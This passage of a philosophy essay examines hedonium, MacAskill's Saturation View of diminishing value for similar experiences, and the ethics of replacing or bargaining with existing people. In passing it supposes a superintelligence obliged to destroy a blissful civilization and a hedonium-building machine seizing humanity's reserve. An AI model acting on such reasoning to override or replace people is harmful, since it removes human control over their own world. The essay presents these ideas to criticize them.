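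MacAskill accepts this consequence. He asks readers to suppose that trillions of perfect replicas of an Egyptian society have already existed, and that we can create either another replica or some new form of life. He thinks it natural to regard the earlier replicas as relevant to that choice. This case is much less absurd than the couple with the tomb, because the Egyptians matter only through their similarity to the people we might create. His Saturation View limits the conflict with separability by letting only similar lives or experiences reduce one another's value.

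Critics who object only to what hedonium leaves out can still accept separability. They can say that a universe of copied Earths would be magnificent, and that anyone who dislikes the repetition is judging it as a spectator.

Supporters of hedonium would lose much more by giving up separability. Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far, with an average welfare of 5, and each blissful device counts as one value-bearer with welfare 100. On the average view, ten trillion devices would raise the average to about 99. Filling the rest of the universe with devices could then raise it by less than 1. On this view, hedonium is still the best thing to make, but nearly all the reason to convert whole galaxies disappears.

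Critics who object to repetition between lives have to give up separability, so the value they assign to a life must depend partly on distant strangers. If a civilization beyond our reach has already built the same Earth many trillions of times, these critics may have to say that building one more here is worth less, even though the people on it would never know about the other copies.

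## A theory on which similar lives add less and less

People who dislike repetition between lives need a theory on which a life can be worth less because other lives resemble it. The most detailed one so far is the Saturation View, which William MacAskill published as a draft in April 2026, though the idea behind it is much older.

### The principle of plenitude

In the thirteenth century, Thomas Aquinas argued that God made many kinds of creature because no single kind could represent divine goodness well enough. An angel is better than a stone, he wrote, but a universe with angels and other things is better than one with only angels. In his *Theodicy* (1710), Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that multiplying one thing, however noble, would be a kind of poverty, and gave the example of a library with a thousand well-bound copies of Virgil.

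The historian Arthur Lovejoy traced this idea from Plato and Plotinus onwards in *The Great Chain of Being* (1936) and named it the principle of plenitude. On this principle, everything that can exist does exist, and the world is better the more it contains. Most of the writers he discussed wanted to explain why a perfect God would create worms as well as angels. God can create both, but a civilization with limited energy has to decide how much of one kind of life to give up for another, and the principle provides no way to decide. Neither does the modern theory that Li and Saad criticize, on which God creates every universe worth creating. On that theory, a universe is worth creating if it is better than nothing, whether or not it differs from the rest.

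Philosophers have also defended variety without appealing to God. In *Brentano and Intrinsic Value* (1986), Roderick Chisholm discusses a principle, in the spirit of Franz Brentano's ethics, that two different goods can make a better whole than two similar ones. Suppose someone can either look at a painting twice or look at it once and then hear a sonata, and each experience is equally good on its own. On this principle, seeing the painting and then hearing the sonata is better than seeing the painting twice.

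### Why variety might be good in itself

MacAskill developed the Saturation View with the philosopher Christian Tarsney. He calls his draft for Forethought a first stab, and the two plan to turn it into a joint paper. Forethought's EA Forum announcement lists that paper as forthcoming, and no later version seems to have appeared by early October 2026. MacAskill thinks the theory is plausible but doesn't claim that anyone should believe it outright.

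MacAskill begins by imagining a moment of love or insight far more wonderful than anything people have experienced, so good that they would give up years of ordinary happiness for it. But another moment is very slightly better and takes the same resources, so the better one repeats almost endlessly throughout the universe and the first never happens. This feels to him like a tremendous loss.

The example isolates repetition well because nothing is wrong with the repeated moment itself. But a hedonist can also call the alternative a loss, since including the neglected moment means giving up one instance of an even better one. The example will persuade only readers who already think the ten-billionth instance is worth less than the first.

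MacAskill also appeals to the variety that most people would want within a very long life. He extends this from one life to many with the impartial observer, a thought experiment that C. I. Lewis and R. M. Hare used before him and that works much like the principle of Live Every Life Once. Utilitarians have used it to support their view, but it supports variety if the observer would rather not live the same life a trillion times. As with Live Every Life Once, repetition matters to the observer only if they remember the earlier lives, and a life lived with those memories is no longer an exact copy.

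MacAskill next argues that the first instance of something can have more value than later ones. Michelangelo's *David* seems to have a value that its replicas lack, and reaching the South Pole for the first time seems a greater achievement than reaching it for the thousandth. He suggests that the same could be true of lives and experiences. To people who think only welfare matters, he offers the explanation that the original statue made a new type of experience possible and the replicas didn't.

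Both examples depend on history. A perfect replica of *David* is worth less partly because Michelangelo didn't carve it, and the thousandth traveller to the Pole follows a known route. Neither reason applies to a feeling of bliss. The examples also suggest that copies lose value faster than MacAskill's theory implies. On the version he prefers, copies lose value only when there are enormous numbers of them, and a second copy is worth almost exactly as much as the first, which few people think is true of a second *David*.

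### Variety as a tool or a hedge

People may value variety only because it is useful. Different people try different things, learn from one another and notice one another's mistakes, so a society that made everyone alike would probably be worse off. Someone used to variety being useful may feel that a uniform universe is defective even when told that everyone in it is as happy as possible.

One reader of Forethought's newsletter argued that the people in a uniform universe wouldn't be so happy. Everyone would be a copy of the same person, so each would remember friends who had never existed. If real friendship is good for people, they would be much worse off than the thought experiment assumes.

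MacAskill agrees that variety is often useful, and that people who are unsure what is valuable should sometimes hedge by making several kinds of thing. He says a uniform universe still seems worse to him after allowing for both, but someone whose intuition came entirely from the usefulness of variety would say the same. Feeling a loss at the moment that never happens doesn't settle the question either, because a lifelong habit of trying new things could produce that feeling in anyone.

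Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* makes a stronger claim for variety, that people discover what is worth wanting by living differently and arguing about the results. The essay follows Wilhelm von Humboldt, who thought that people need a variety of situations to develop their abilities, and John Stuart Mill, who defended "experiments in living" because nobody can work out in advance which way of life will suit them. This is a good argument against letting anyone choose now which pattern to copy. But if the experiments ever finished and everyone agreed on the best life, the argument would give no reason against copying that life. The essay replies that the experiments can't finish because, as Karl Popper argued, we can't anticipate today what people will learn only tomorrow.

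### How the theory works

The Saturation View starts by sorting value-bearers into qualitative types. MacAskill prefers to treat experiences as the value-bearers. Joy, awe and cosiness might be different types, as might a sight and a sound, or a pleasure that grows and one that fades. A type doesn't specify a level of welfare, so a mild experience and an intense one can belong to the same type.

Some types are more alike than others, so the theory also needs a distance between types. MacAskill compares the resulting landscape to a colour wheel in a dark room, where each experience puts current into tiny lamps above its own hue and the hues nearby. The value of a world depends on how brightly its experiences light the wheel:

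1. Each good experience adds intensity at its own type, in proportion to its welfare, and usually less at nearby types. Beyond a certain distance, its reach, it adds none.
2. The intensities at each point of the landscape add up.
3. A saturation function, φ, converts the intensity at each point into illumination. It rises more and more slowly and never passes 1.
4. The value of the world is the total illumination across the landscape.

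Let experience *i* have type *t*ᵢ and welfare *u*ᵢ, and let *d*(*t*ᵢ, *s*) be its distance from a point *s*. The intensity at *s* is

*I*(*s*) = *u*₁*h*(*d*(*t*₁, *s*)) + *u*₂*h*(*d*(*t*₂, *s*)) + …,

where *h* falls from 1 at distance zero to 0 at the edge of the experience's reach. In the full theory, better experiences can reach farther. The value of all the good experiences is

*V* = ∫ *C*(*s*) φ(*I*(*s*)) d*μ*(*s*).

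The integral sums over the whole landscape, where *μ* measures the size of each region and *C*(*s*) is the value available at *s* when it is fully lit. By default, MacAskill makes the same calculation for bad experiences and subtracts the result. He assumes that *C* has a finite total, so there is a limit to how good any world can be, even one with infinitely many people.

Steps 2 and 4 are ordinary addition, and the theory differs from a weighted total only in φ. If φ(*x*) were *x*, each experience would contribute a fixed amount however many others resembled it, and the best plan would again be to repeat whatever contributed the most per unit of resource.

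### Nine cells

MacAskill illustrates the theory with a three-by-three grid. The centre cell is for experiences with welfare very close to zero, and the eight outer cells are for experiences that are clearly good or bad. An experience in an outer cell divides its welfare equally among that cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. An experience in a corner cell therefore lights four cells, and one in the middle of a side lights six. The saturation function is φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5, and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.

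Suppose a world contains two good experiences of a corner type, with welfare 3 and 5, and one of the side type next to it, with welfare 6. It also contains a bad experience of a different corner type, with welfare −4. Together, the corner pleasures add 8/4 = 2 to each of four cells. The side pleasure adds 6/6 = 1 to each of six cells, which include those four. Four cells therefore have an intensity of 3 and two have 1, so the pleasures are worth 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The pain has an intensity of 1 in each of four cells, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2, so the world is worth 2.

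Now compare a monoculture of one side type with a varied world that divides the same total welfare equally among all eight outer types:

| Total welfare | Value of the monoculture | Value of the varied world |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 6 | 3.00 | 3.49 |
| 60 | 5.45 | 7.71 |
| 600 | 5.94 | 8.85 |
| 6,000 | 5.99 | 8.98 |

The monoculture's value always stays below 6, because it adds value in only six cells and each cell's value stays below 1. The varied world adds value in all nine cells, so its total can approach 9. Variety makes almost no difference when total welfare is small, but when total welfare is large, variety outweighs any advantage in efficiency, since 60 units of welfare spread across eight types are worth more than any amount of a single type.

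The theory doesn't rule out making some hedonium. Blissful devices would be very good examples of one kind of life, and a civilization would probably want some lives of that kind. But each additional copy would add less, so the civilization would eventually have little reason to make more.

### How many copies are too many

In the nine-cell example, similar experiences begin to lose value immediately. MacAskill prefers soft saturation, on which the values of similar experiences add up almost exactly until there are very many of them. One function of this kind is *x* divided by the *k*th root of 1 + *x*ᵏ. The example uses *k* = 1. With *k* = 10, when copies have brought a region halfway to its limit, their total value is still within about one part in 10,000 of their plain sum. MacAskill compares the total view to Newtonian physics, which is accurate except under unusual conditions.

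How unusual the conditions must be depends on how many replicas it takes to get halfway to the limit for their type, which nobody knows. In an example MacAskill gives, it takes trillions of trillions of trillions, or about 10³⁶. Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster could run 10³⁸ human minds at once. With MacAskill's figure and the function from the nine-cell example, 10³⁸ identical lives would reach 99 percent of the limit, and a second supercluster of them would add only about half a percent more.

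But if it took 10⁶⁰ replicas to get halfway, even a supercluster that ran 10³⁸ copies at a time for a billion years would be worth almost exactly the sum of its lives. Hedonium would then be nearly as good a use of the supercluster as the total view implies. Softer saturation makes the theory more believable in ordinary cases, but it also allows a larger monoculture.

### What else the limit does

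MacAskill's last argument for variety is that it helps with other problems in population ethics, including the Repugnant Conclusion. In the nine-cell example, barely good experiences light only the centre cell, so any number of them together is worth less than 1. A world of excellent experiences can be worth nearly 9, which is more than any population of barely good ones.

The full theory needs a similar assumption, that barely good experiences, in any number and arrangement, are worth less than what better experiences can achieve. MacAskill calls this low-welfare confinement and offers some independent support for it. Riding a bicycle can be almost neutral, but a flash of creative insight can't, so mild experiences may be unable to reach parts of the landscape.

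The theory has more trouble limiting the combined value of lives that mix great joy with nearly as much pain. A reader of Forethought's announcement argued that such lives could be endlessly varied, because there may be no limit to how complex an experience can be. Enough of them, each barely worth living, could then outweigh a population of wonderful lives. The reader assumed that the value of different types of experience adds up without limit, but it doesn't if the landscape's total value is finite. Still, if experiences are what has value, MacAskill accepts a version of the Repugnant Conclusion involving such lives, and says it doesn't seem repugnant to him.

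The limit also affects gambles. If no world can be worth more than 9, a guaranteed world worth 4.5 is better than any gamble that offers less than a 50% chance of a better world and nothing otherwise. By contrast, someone who maximizes expected total pleasure should give up a guaranteed utopia for a tiny chance of enough hedonium.

### Whether variety has to benefit someone

Thornley objected that choosing Variety over Homogeneity benefits nobody. In his comment on Forethought's newsletter, he adds that it's possible nobody in the varied universe cares about its variety, and that even the person who chose it wouldn't care once they were living there. He cites Bostrom's remark that a utopia should be judged by how good it is to live in rather than how interesting it is to look at.

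In his replies for Forethought, MacAskill says that the value of variety belongs to the pattern of value in the world and was never supposed to be a benefit to each person. His theory also implies that if everyone's type stays the same, making someone better off and nobody worse off always improves the world. Making the monk happier as a monk is therefore always an improvement. Variety can count against raising his welfare only if doing so would also turn him into another composer.

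Some critics suspect that variety between lives is good only for an imaginary spectator. Suppose two people live on planets that will never exchange a signal. In one world, both spend the evening listening to the same string quartet. In another, one listens to the quartet while the other swims in a warm lake, and both evenings are just as pleasant as in the first world. Neither person would gain anything by switching worlds, yet the Saturation View ranks the second world higher. The critics conclude that anyone who prefers the second world is picturing both planets from above and counting a viewer's boredom against the first.

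A defender of the Saturation View can answer that nobody feels the total of everyone's pleasure either, so the total view also judges from a viewpoint that no one has. The critics can reply that a total counts only what people feel, while the Saturation View lowers the value of a feeling because of its similarity to other feelings, which nobody feels. I think many people will find this difference decisive.

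But it helps supporters of hedonium less than it may seem to. Li and Saad discuss a person-affecting view, on which one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone who exists in both. A blissful device exists only if someone builds it, so on this view building one doesn't make the world better. Supporters of hedonium therefore also have to reject this view.

### Aliens, twins and eccentrics

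On the Saturation View, the value of a life can depend on strangers it will never affect. The arguments from the ancient Egyptians and distant aliens were meant to discredit this kind of dependence. Li and Saad extend the objection to universes that have no causal connection with ours, and find it implausible that what we should do here could depend on them.

MacAskill answers that populations affect each other's value only where the regions they light overlap. If human and alien experiences light separate regions, the value of both populations together is exactly the sum of their separate values, and the aliens make no difference to our choices. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a theory on which further lives add less because of how many lives there are, whatever they are like, so there the aliens nearly always make a difference. MacAskill expects overlap to be rare for small populations,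 because he thinks each type lights only a tiny part of the landscape. (The nine-cell grid is too small to show this, since every outer type also lights the centre.)

This answer works well for aliens whose minds are nothing like ours, but it does little to help hedonists. Civilizations looking for the most efficient way to produce pleasure might all build the same device. If they had already filled enough galaxies with it, making more here would add very little value, so a hedonist who accepted the Saturation View would have to guess what other civilizations had built.

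A reader of Forethought's newsletter who has an identical twin with a very similar life asked whether the theory meant he had less moral worth than other people. With soft saturation, two similar lives are worth almost exactly twice as much as one, so having a twin makes practically no difference to how much his life adds. The theory also ranks outcomes, and doesn't by itself determine what anyone is owed.

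With much larger numbers, similarity could affect whom it is best to help. If the theory assigned value to whole lives, it could be better to help someone with a very unusual life than a worse-off person whose life resembled many others, even if the unusual person gained less. This is a major reason why MacAskill prefers to count experiences instead, since even someone with a very unusual life presumably feels much the same relief as anyone else when a toothache stops.

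Counting experiences doesn't fully solve the problem. Another reader objected that giving one person the first M&M ever eaten could be better than giving any number of people lives of perfect bliss, if enough people had already had that kind of bliss. In one cell of the example, the first unit of intensity adds 0.5 to the world's value and the thousandth adds about 0.000001. A new pleasure can therefore be worth about half a million times as much as an equally good but familiar one. With soft saturation, such cases still arise, but only in populations far larger than any that exist today.

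A reader named Vitalik worried that the theory could favor inequality. If a billion people had the same fairly good life, it might be better to turn one of them into a wealthy tycoon than to share extra resources equally. MacAskill agrees in his replies for Forethought that this can happen, but points out that the tycoon would also have to live differently, because greater welfare alone wouldn't make the tycoon's experiences a new type. Inequality never improves the outcome when variety stays the same.

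### A universe that is already full

If the universe is infinite and varied enough, every possible experience may already occur infinitely many times. Readers of Forethought's newsletter and of MacAskill's replies concluded that nothing we did could then make the universe better or worse, and one added that even murder would make no difference.

MacAskill accepts that the simplest version of his theory has this consequence, and writes in his draft for Forethought that we may well live in such a universe. He leans towards a version that measures intensity with hyperreal numbers, which include infinitesimals (positive numbers smaller than any ordinary fraction). On this version, even an infinitely bright region is still infinitesimally below its limit, so one more happy experience makes the world very slightly better.

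This preserves the judgement that helping people is better than harming them, but it makes the difference infinitesimal. Someone who thought the universe was probably full should then act almost entirely as if it weren't, because any chance of doing an ordinary amount of good in a universe that isn't full outweighs an infinitesimal improvement in a full one.

The Saturation View handles an infinite universe without variety better than a theory that simply adds up pleasure. Suppose infinitely many copies of one blissful device already exist. Their total pleasure is infinite and stays infinite whatever anyone adds. On the Saturation View, adding even a few lives of very different types still makes this universe better by an ordinary amount.

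### Suffering that hardly counts

MacAskill considers the treatment of suffering the strongest argument against his view. If bad experiences saturate as good ones do, further suffering can add almost nothing to how bad the world is. Suppose one region of the landscape already has suffering of intensity 999. With the function from the example, that region contributes 0.999 to the world's badness and can never contribute as much as 1, so any amount of further suffering there makes the world worse by less than 0.001. A faint new pleasure of intensity 0.002, in a region that was dark before, adds about 0.002. On this view, it would therefore be better to add the pleasure along with a trillion more tortured lives in that first region than to do nothing.

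The theory implies the same about dolorium. If enough of it existed, filling another galaxy with the same pattern would hardly make the universe worse, although each new piece would suffer as much as the first. Many people who feel that the trillionth copy of a blissful experience adds little will deny that the trillionth copy of an experience of torture adds little. This is some evidence against the theory's explanation of their dislike of hedonium, because if similarity alone made experiences count for less, it should do so for pain too. It is easier to understand why their reaction doesn't extend to pain if they are really imagining boredom or the loss of something useful.

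MacAskill could instead limit how much goodness can add up but not how much suffering can. But then a tiny probability of enough suffering would outweigh any utopia. A universe of vast bliss plus enough lives barely not worth living would also be worse than a universe of terrible suffering. As the Cosmos Institute points out, he has to choose between limiting suffering, which makes further suffering count for little, and not limiting it, which brings back the wild gambles he wanted to avoid.

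MacAskill might also set the limit on badness much further from zero than the limit on goodness. Cases where extra suffering adds little badness would then arise only with astronomical numbers of near-copies. But some large and varied populations of suffering beings would be so bad that no amount of happiness could make up for them. He isn't sure whether that is a problem or an advantage.

In his draft for Forethought, MacAskill defends his view by arguing that any theory with a limit on badness has similar implications when combined with maximizing expected value. Suppose the universe is equally likely to be empty or already full of suffering. You can do nothing, or you can act and add one barely happy life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it is full. If badness has a limit and the full universe is close enough to it, acting has the higher expected value. This is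 a fair point against other theories with limits, but a supporter of the total view can reject all theories with limits and accept the gambles.

It is also unclear whether variety makes suffering worse. MacAskill has a weak intuition that a hell where everyone suffers a different torture is worse than one where everyone suffers the same torture. Hells in literature are mostly varied, as in Dante, but Sisyphus's punishment is terrible partly because it never changes. In his replies for Forethought, MacAskill suggests a version of the theory with many types of pleasure but only one type of pain, on which varied tortures are no worse than uniform ones. But then all pains would count toward the same limit, so further suffering could add very little badness even if no two victims had anything in common.

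### Who decides what counts as similar

A reader of Forethought's newsletter imagined a life with every major kind of good experience, including friendship, romance, scholarship, sport and art, and asked how bad it would be to copy that life forever. If types are broad, it wouldn't be bad at all. In the nine-cell example, copies of one life that includes experiences of all eight outer types can approach a value of 9, because the theory bases value on the variety of experiences, regardless of how they are divided into lives.

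If types are narrow, the same life covers almost none of the landscape. MacAskill thinks that coming close to the best possible world would take trillions of trillions of forms of life or experience. Suppose the landscape has 10²⁴ regions. Someone who had an experience in a new region every second for a century would cover about 3 billion of them. An Earth of ten billion such people, with no overlap between their regions, would cover about 0.003 percent of the landscape. Copying that Earth would leave nearly all the possible value unrealized. But a landscape divided this finely might also have separate regions for experiences that differ only trivially, such as in the shade of a wall, and then a universe of almost identical experiences could score very highly.

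For now, MacAskill suggests treating types and distances "just as mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", where an axiology is a ranking of outcomes. He doesn't claim to have discovered the right map, and he leaves open whether some independent notion of similarity could replace these structures. The Cosmos Institute objects that if theorists draw the map to match their own intuitions, the calculation will only reproduce those intuitions.

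Whether a monoculture can match a varied world may depend on whether each region's value has a limit. One reader of Forethought's newsletter asked why it should have one, when value could keep growing ever more slowly, as a logarithm does. Both rules reward variety. Suppose all nine cells have an intensity of 100. With φ(*x*) = *x*/(*x* + 1), this world is worth about 8.9, and no monoculture can match it. With ln(1 + *x*), it is worth about 41.5, and a monoculture that lights six cells matches it once the intensity in each reaches about 1,014. That takes roughly seven times as much total welfare, which might be easy if the repeated pattern were efficient enough.

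A dislike of tiling therefore supports some kind of diminishing returns, but it doesn't establish the stronger claim that no amount of hedonium could be as good as a varied universe, which requires the limit. MacAskill says the limit makes sense because there is only so much of the landscape to light, but he also defends it because it avoids fanatical gambles and the Repugnant Conclusion.

The Saturation View was built to fit considered judgements, so it can't provide much independent support for them. Philosophers often build ethical theories this way, and it is not a good reason to reject the view. Better support would come from sensible answers in cases that weren't used to design the theory. Suffering is the obvious place to look for such cases, and MacAskill himself thinks the theory has the most trouble there.

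## What would be owed to existing people and to those who disagree

Ranking outcomes doesn't settle what anyone may do to people who stand in the way of a better one. If hedonium is the best use of matter, that includes the matter in people's bodies, homes and sun.

### The replacement objection

In *The world destruction argument*, Knutsson (2019) revives an objection that the philosopher Dale Jamieson described in 1984. Suppose everyone alive today died painlessly and was replaced by a new person who was just as happy. Total happiness would be the same, so a utilitarian would have no complaint. Hedonium makes the objection harder to answer because the replacements would produce more pleasure than the people they replaced, so classical utilitarianism would require the killing as well as permit it.

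A maximizer of pleasure would have reason to replace existing people even if they were happy. Suppose ten billion people live in perfect contentment, each with 100 units of pleasure, for a total of 10¹². If their solar system would yield 10¹⁵ units as hedonium, keeping them alive loses 99.9 percent of the pleasure available there. They occupy only one of the 10¹³ star systems in the Virgo Supercluster, but a maximizer has as much reason to convert the last system as the first.

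Knutsson calls the extreme case Suboptimal Paradise. Nobody in this world suffers, but someone can kill everyone and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total. Classical utilitarianism implies that doing so would be right.

Some of the horror comes from the killing and some from the replacement. The utilitarian philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö has written warmly about replacement. He thinks people should step down if wiser and happier beings could take their place, and he pictures a starry sky in which every light is a blissful robot. Knutsson allows that Tännsjö may have something peaceful and gradual in mind. If everyone agreed to have no more children, many people would find it sad, but nobody would be a victim. Under classical utilitarianism, the difference between gradual replacement and killing isn't fundamental. The gradual version is better only if it produces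 more pleasure, and waiting a century for people to die of old age would delay hedonium production in their solar system by a century.

### Pearce's gradients of bliss

Pearce avoids this conclusion by putting the prevention of suffering above everything else. In the interview *The Hedonistic Imperative: 30 Years On* (Pearce and Joy, 2025), he discusses his lexical negative utilitarianism, which holds that less suffering is always better and that happiness matters only as a tiebreaker between outcomes with equal suffering. He says that, unlike classical utilitarianism, this view doesn't oblige a superintelligence to destroy a blissful civilization with a utilitronium shockwave.

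The tiebreaker makes this less reassuring than it sounds. If a civilization's members never suffer, neither the civilization nor the hedonium their matter could become contains any suffering, so the tiebreaker favours the hedonium as the happier outcome. Pearce could answer that a tiebreaker creates no duty, since he says negative utilitarians believe our duties end once nobody suffers. But if the civilization had even a small chance of producing one more toothache, and hedonium had none, his view would favour conversion to prevent suffering.

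Pearce wants life animated by "gradients of bliss". People's moods would still rise and fall with events, but they would stay far above the present range. On an invented scale where moods now run from −10 to 10, future moods might run from 60 to 100. A drop from 90 to 70 could alert someone to an unsafe bridge, as a drop from 5 to −5 does now, and 70 would still feel better than anything people have felt so far.

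Pearce thinks intelligence depends on this variation, because a mind that feels the same reward whatever happens can't tell good news from bad. Beings in constant orgasm would also tend to lose out to beings that responded to their surroundings, and someone would still need to look after the universe. The variation also matters for personal identity. People who imagine turning into utilitronium expect to lose themselves, whereas raising someone's usual mood seems to leave most of their memories, values and preferences in place. Pearce doesn't claim to know whether this continuity is real or whether it matters ethically. In the interview, he suggests studying Jo Cameron, a woman with a rare genetic disposition to happiness, to learn what it is like to be innately but not uniformly happy.

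Existing people have less to fear from this plan than from hedonium, but they aren't entirely safe. When Joy asks whether human minds have a place in the future, Pearce says no and adds that archaic humans should be "reprogrammed or retired". Classical utilitarians would object that the plan produces less pleasure than it could. If minds that average 80 also need machinery for thinking, the same resources would produce more pleasure as devices that stay at 100.

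### Knutsson's countercharge

The form of negative utilitarianism that counts only suffering also implies that someone who could painlessly kill every sentient being on Earth ought to do it, if that would minimize suffering. Philosophers have raised this as an objection since the 1950s, and many of them prefer classical utilitarianism. Knutsson argues that the objection gives them no reason for that preference, because the replacement cases count at least as heavily against classical utilitarianism.

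In some cases, classical utilitarianism implies that killing is right and negative utilitarianism doesn't. Suppose life on Earth would contain 100 units of pleasure and 10 of pain, while its replacements would have 1,000 of pleasure and 400 of pain. Pleasure minus pain would rise from 90 to 600, so a classical utilitarian should kill everyone, but a negative utilitarian shouldn't, because pain would rise from 10 to 400. Knutsson also thinks that killing is least objectionable when it prevents something worse, as when a vet puts down an injured animal or a police officer shoots someone who is about to kill. Creating extra pleasure for beings who don't yet exist seems a much weaker justification.

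Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, concedes that many common objections to it have counterparts that apply to classical utilitarianism. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson’s “Against Negative Utilitarianism”* quotes this concession and disputes the new objections he offers instead.

Knutsson's argument only compares the two theories, so anyone who finds both monstrous can accept it. His own view goes further. He thinks no experience is better than neutral, and reports that even his major accomplishments felt mainly like relief. If he is right, hedonium would be no better than empty space, so there would be no case for creating it.

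### Rights, and their limits

A supporter of hedonium can answer the replacement objection by accepting that people have rights. On a deontological theory, some acts are wrong even when they have the best results. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that such theories often treat giving away one's own possessions as admirable but optional, and giving away other people's as forbidden. Someone who accepts such rights is no longer a classical utilitarian, but can still think that a universe of hedonium would be the best outcome. These rights would protect inhabited planets, but it is less clear that they would protect a galaxy nobody has visited.

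Rights also protect people less once other beings have them. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at getting well-being from resources. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds alive for a year, it could support 120 months of life instead of one. If a government paid everyone the same basic income and digital minds could copy themselves easily, they could soon exhaust the budget, and the equal payment would fall below what a human being needs to live. This problem comes from ordinary ideas about fairness, even without utilitarianism. A simple blissful device may have no claim to an income, but if happiness requires a richer mind, as Armstrong suspects, each unit of hedonium might have a claim as strong as ours.

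People who think morality is about benefiting those who exist, not creating more beings to benefit, can refuse to make super-beneficiaries. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument no longer applies once super-beneficiaries exist. In its strict form, it also implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations.

Utilitarians who don't accept rights can say that killing everyone is very unlikely to be the best option in practice. Knutsson agrees that both kinds of utilitarian have strong tactical reasons to accommodate other people's wishes. Hare argued that a utilitarian usually does best by acquiring firm dispositions, such as an unwillingness to kill, instead of calculating each time. Knutsson answers that killing everyone could still be right by utilitarianism's own standard. He adds that if vast amounts of well-being were at stake, it would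 probably be best for at least someone, such as a dictator, to be prepared to make an exception.

### Dividing the universe

Nearly all the matter within reach is far from anyone, so perhaps most of it could become hedonium while people keep what they need. Haggstrom (2014) quotes a passage from *Superintelligence* in which Bostrom imagines converting almost the entire accessible universe into hedonium and keeping a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, for existing people. Pearce suggests a similar compromise, with an island of minds living on gradients of bliss in a universe of utilitronium. He expects most people who refuse conversion not to care about the rest, just as most people today wouldn't care if someone converted a rock on the far side of the moon. The EA Forum poster who wanted to spare inhabited solar systems added that this would let art and culture continue there, in case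 existence has some meaning beyond pleasure.

Such a division can satisfy both sides because they value resources differently. For the hedonist, twice as much hedonium is always twice as good. People who want long and happy lives among their friends gain a great deal from their first few planets, but probably very little from a second galaxy. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill 2025) calls views easygoing if they count a wide range of futures as close to the best, and fussy if they don't.

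Shulman and Bostrom compare giving all resources to humans, giving them all to super-beneficiaries, and giving humans 0.01 percent and super-beneficiaries the rest. They think the third option could be at least 90 percent as desirable as the first from an ordinary human perspective. For example, let *h* be the share of resources that becomes hedonium and *y* the share reserved for existing people and their descendants. Suppose the hedonist scores outcomes at 100*h*, and those people score them at 100*y*/(*y* + 0.00001), which rises steeply at first and then hardly at all.

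| Division | Hedonist's score | Existing people's score |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to people | 0 | 100 |
| Everything to hedonium | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01% to people, the rest to hedonium | 99.99 | 91 |
| A coin toss between the first two | 50 | 50 |

If ten billion people shared 0.01 percent of the stars in the Virgo Supercluster, or a billion stars, each person would have a tenth of a star. If the stars were like the Sun, each person would have about two trillion times as much power as all of humanity uses today.

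Their descendants would be harder to provide for. The reserve could hold 10¹⁹ people, by Bostrom's estimate of ten billion biological people per star. A population that grew by 1 percent a year would reach that number in about 2,100 years. A group that had been content with little would then want as much as it could get, so the agreement would have to limit reproduction. Shulman and Bostrom argue that such limits can be fair. They say societies would probably restrict how many babies anyone could make if people could make one every few minutes from garden waste.

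The hedonist's loss is a small fraction of the total but large in absolute terms. Bostrom's figures imply that a billion stars could run 10³⁴ human minds at once, and hedonium might be far more efficient. A hedonist who was certain of the theory and able to take everything would see the reserve as sacrificing at least that many blissful lives for the sake of ten billion people. To accept the reserve, a hedonist who doesn't believe in rights would need some doubt about the theory or some reason to bargain with people who reject it.

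### Hedging and bargaining

An agent who doubts their theory can hedge by reserving some resources for what the alternatives value. Suppose the agent assigns probability *p* to hedonism and 1 − *p* to the existing people's view, and uses the scores above. Converting everything has an expected score of 100*p*. Keeping the reserve has an expected score of 99.99*p* + 91(1 − *p*), which is higher unless *p* is above about 99.99 percent.

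This result depends on scoring both views from 0 to 100. If the agent counts lives instead, keeping the reserve means giving up 10³⁴ blissful lives for at most 10¹⁹ human ones. A probability of hedonism just above one in 10¹⁵ would then justify converting everything. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that some ways of handling moral uncertainty favour giving everything to super-beneficiaries even when this is probably not the best use of resources. They find it more plausible that an uncertain agent should set something aside for existing humans, but philosophers haven't agreed on how to compare the scales of different moral theories.

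Two groups can each be certain of their own view and still prefer a bargain to a fight. If the hedonists have a 99 percent chance of controlling everything and otherwise get nothing, their expected score is 99, so they should accept the division, which gives them 99.99. The existing people should accept it too, unless their own chance of controlling everything is above 91 percent.

The two arrangements protect people for different reasons. A group's share in a hedge depends on how likely the agent thinks it is that the group's claims matter, while its share in a bargain depends on its power. Shulman and Bostrom worry that basing shares on power comes close to "might makes right". If the agent studies the question for a thousand years and becomes certain of hedonism, it no longer has a reason to keep the reserve as a hedge, but a bargain is supposed to hold even then.

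Making the agreement last may be the hardest part, because intelligent machines could vastly outnumber the people in the reserve. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement, though they question whether it is acceptable to engineer someone's preferences to guarantee their consent. Simple hedonium makes no plans, so it couldn't try to take the Milky Way, but the machine that builds it still could.

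A bargain also needs an initial division of resources. The commenter on the EA Forum proposal who refused to hand over nearly everything was happy for hedonists to convert their own part of the reachable universe, and to trade for more bliss wherever that meant giving up little. If everyone started with an equal share, hedonists might own a tiny fraction of each galaxy. Forethought argues that even a small minority could end up with most of the distant galaxies through trade, because many people would care more about places near home. Hedonists could give up their claims in the Milky Way in return for galaxies that nobody else wanted. Groups might also trade because they differ in how soon they want resources.

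### Where division fails

Trade achieves much less when both sides want everything. Suppose one group wants to fill the universe with hedonium and another wants to fill it with copies of an improved Earth, and each values resources in proportion to their amount. An even split gives each group half of what it wants, which is no better on average than tossing a coin for the whole universe. Even two hedonists could have this problem if they disagreed about which experience is best or which kind of device can feel it. Because they care about the same thing, their disagreement would be hard to settle. Forethought compares them to two people who both value worship but believe in different gods.

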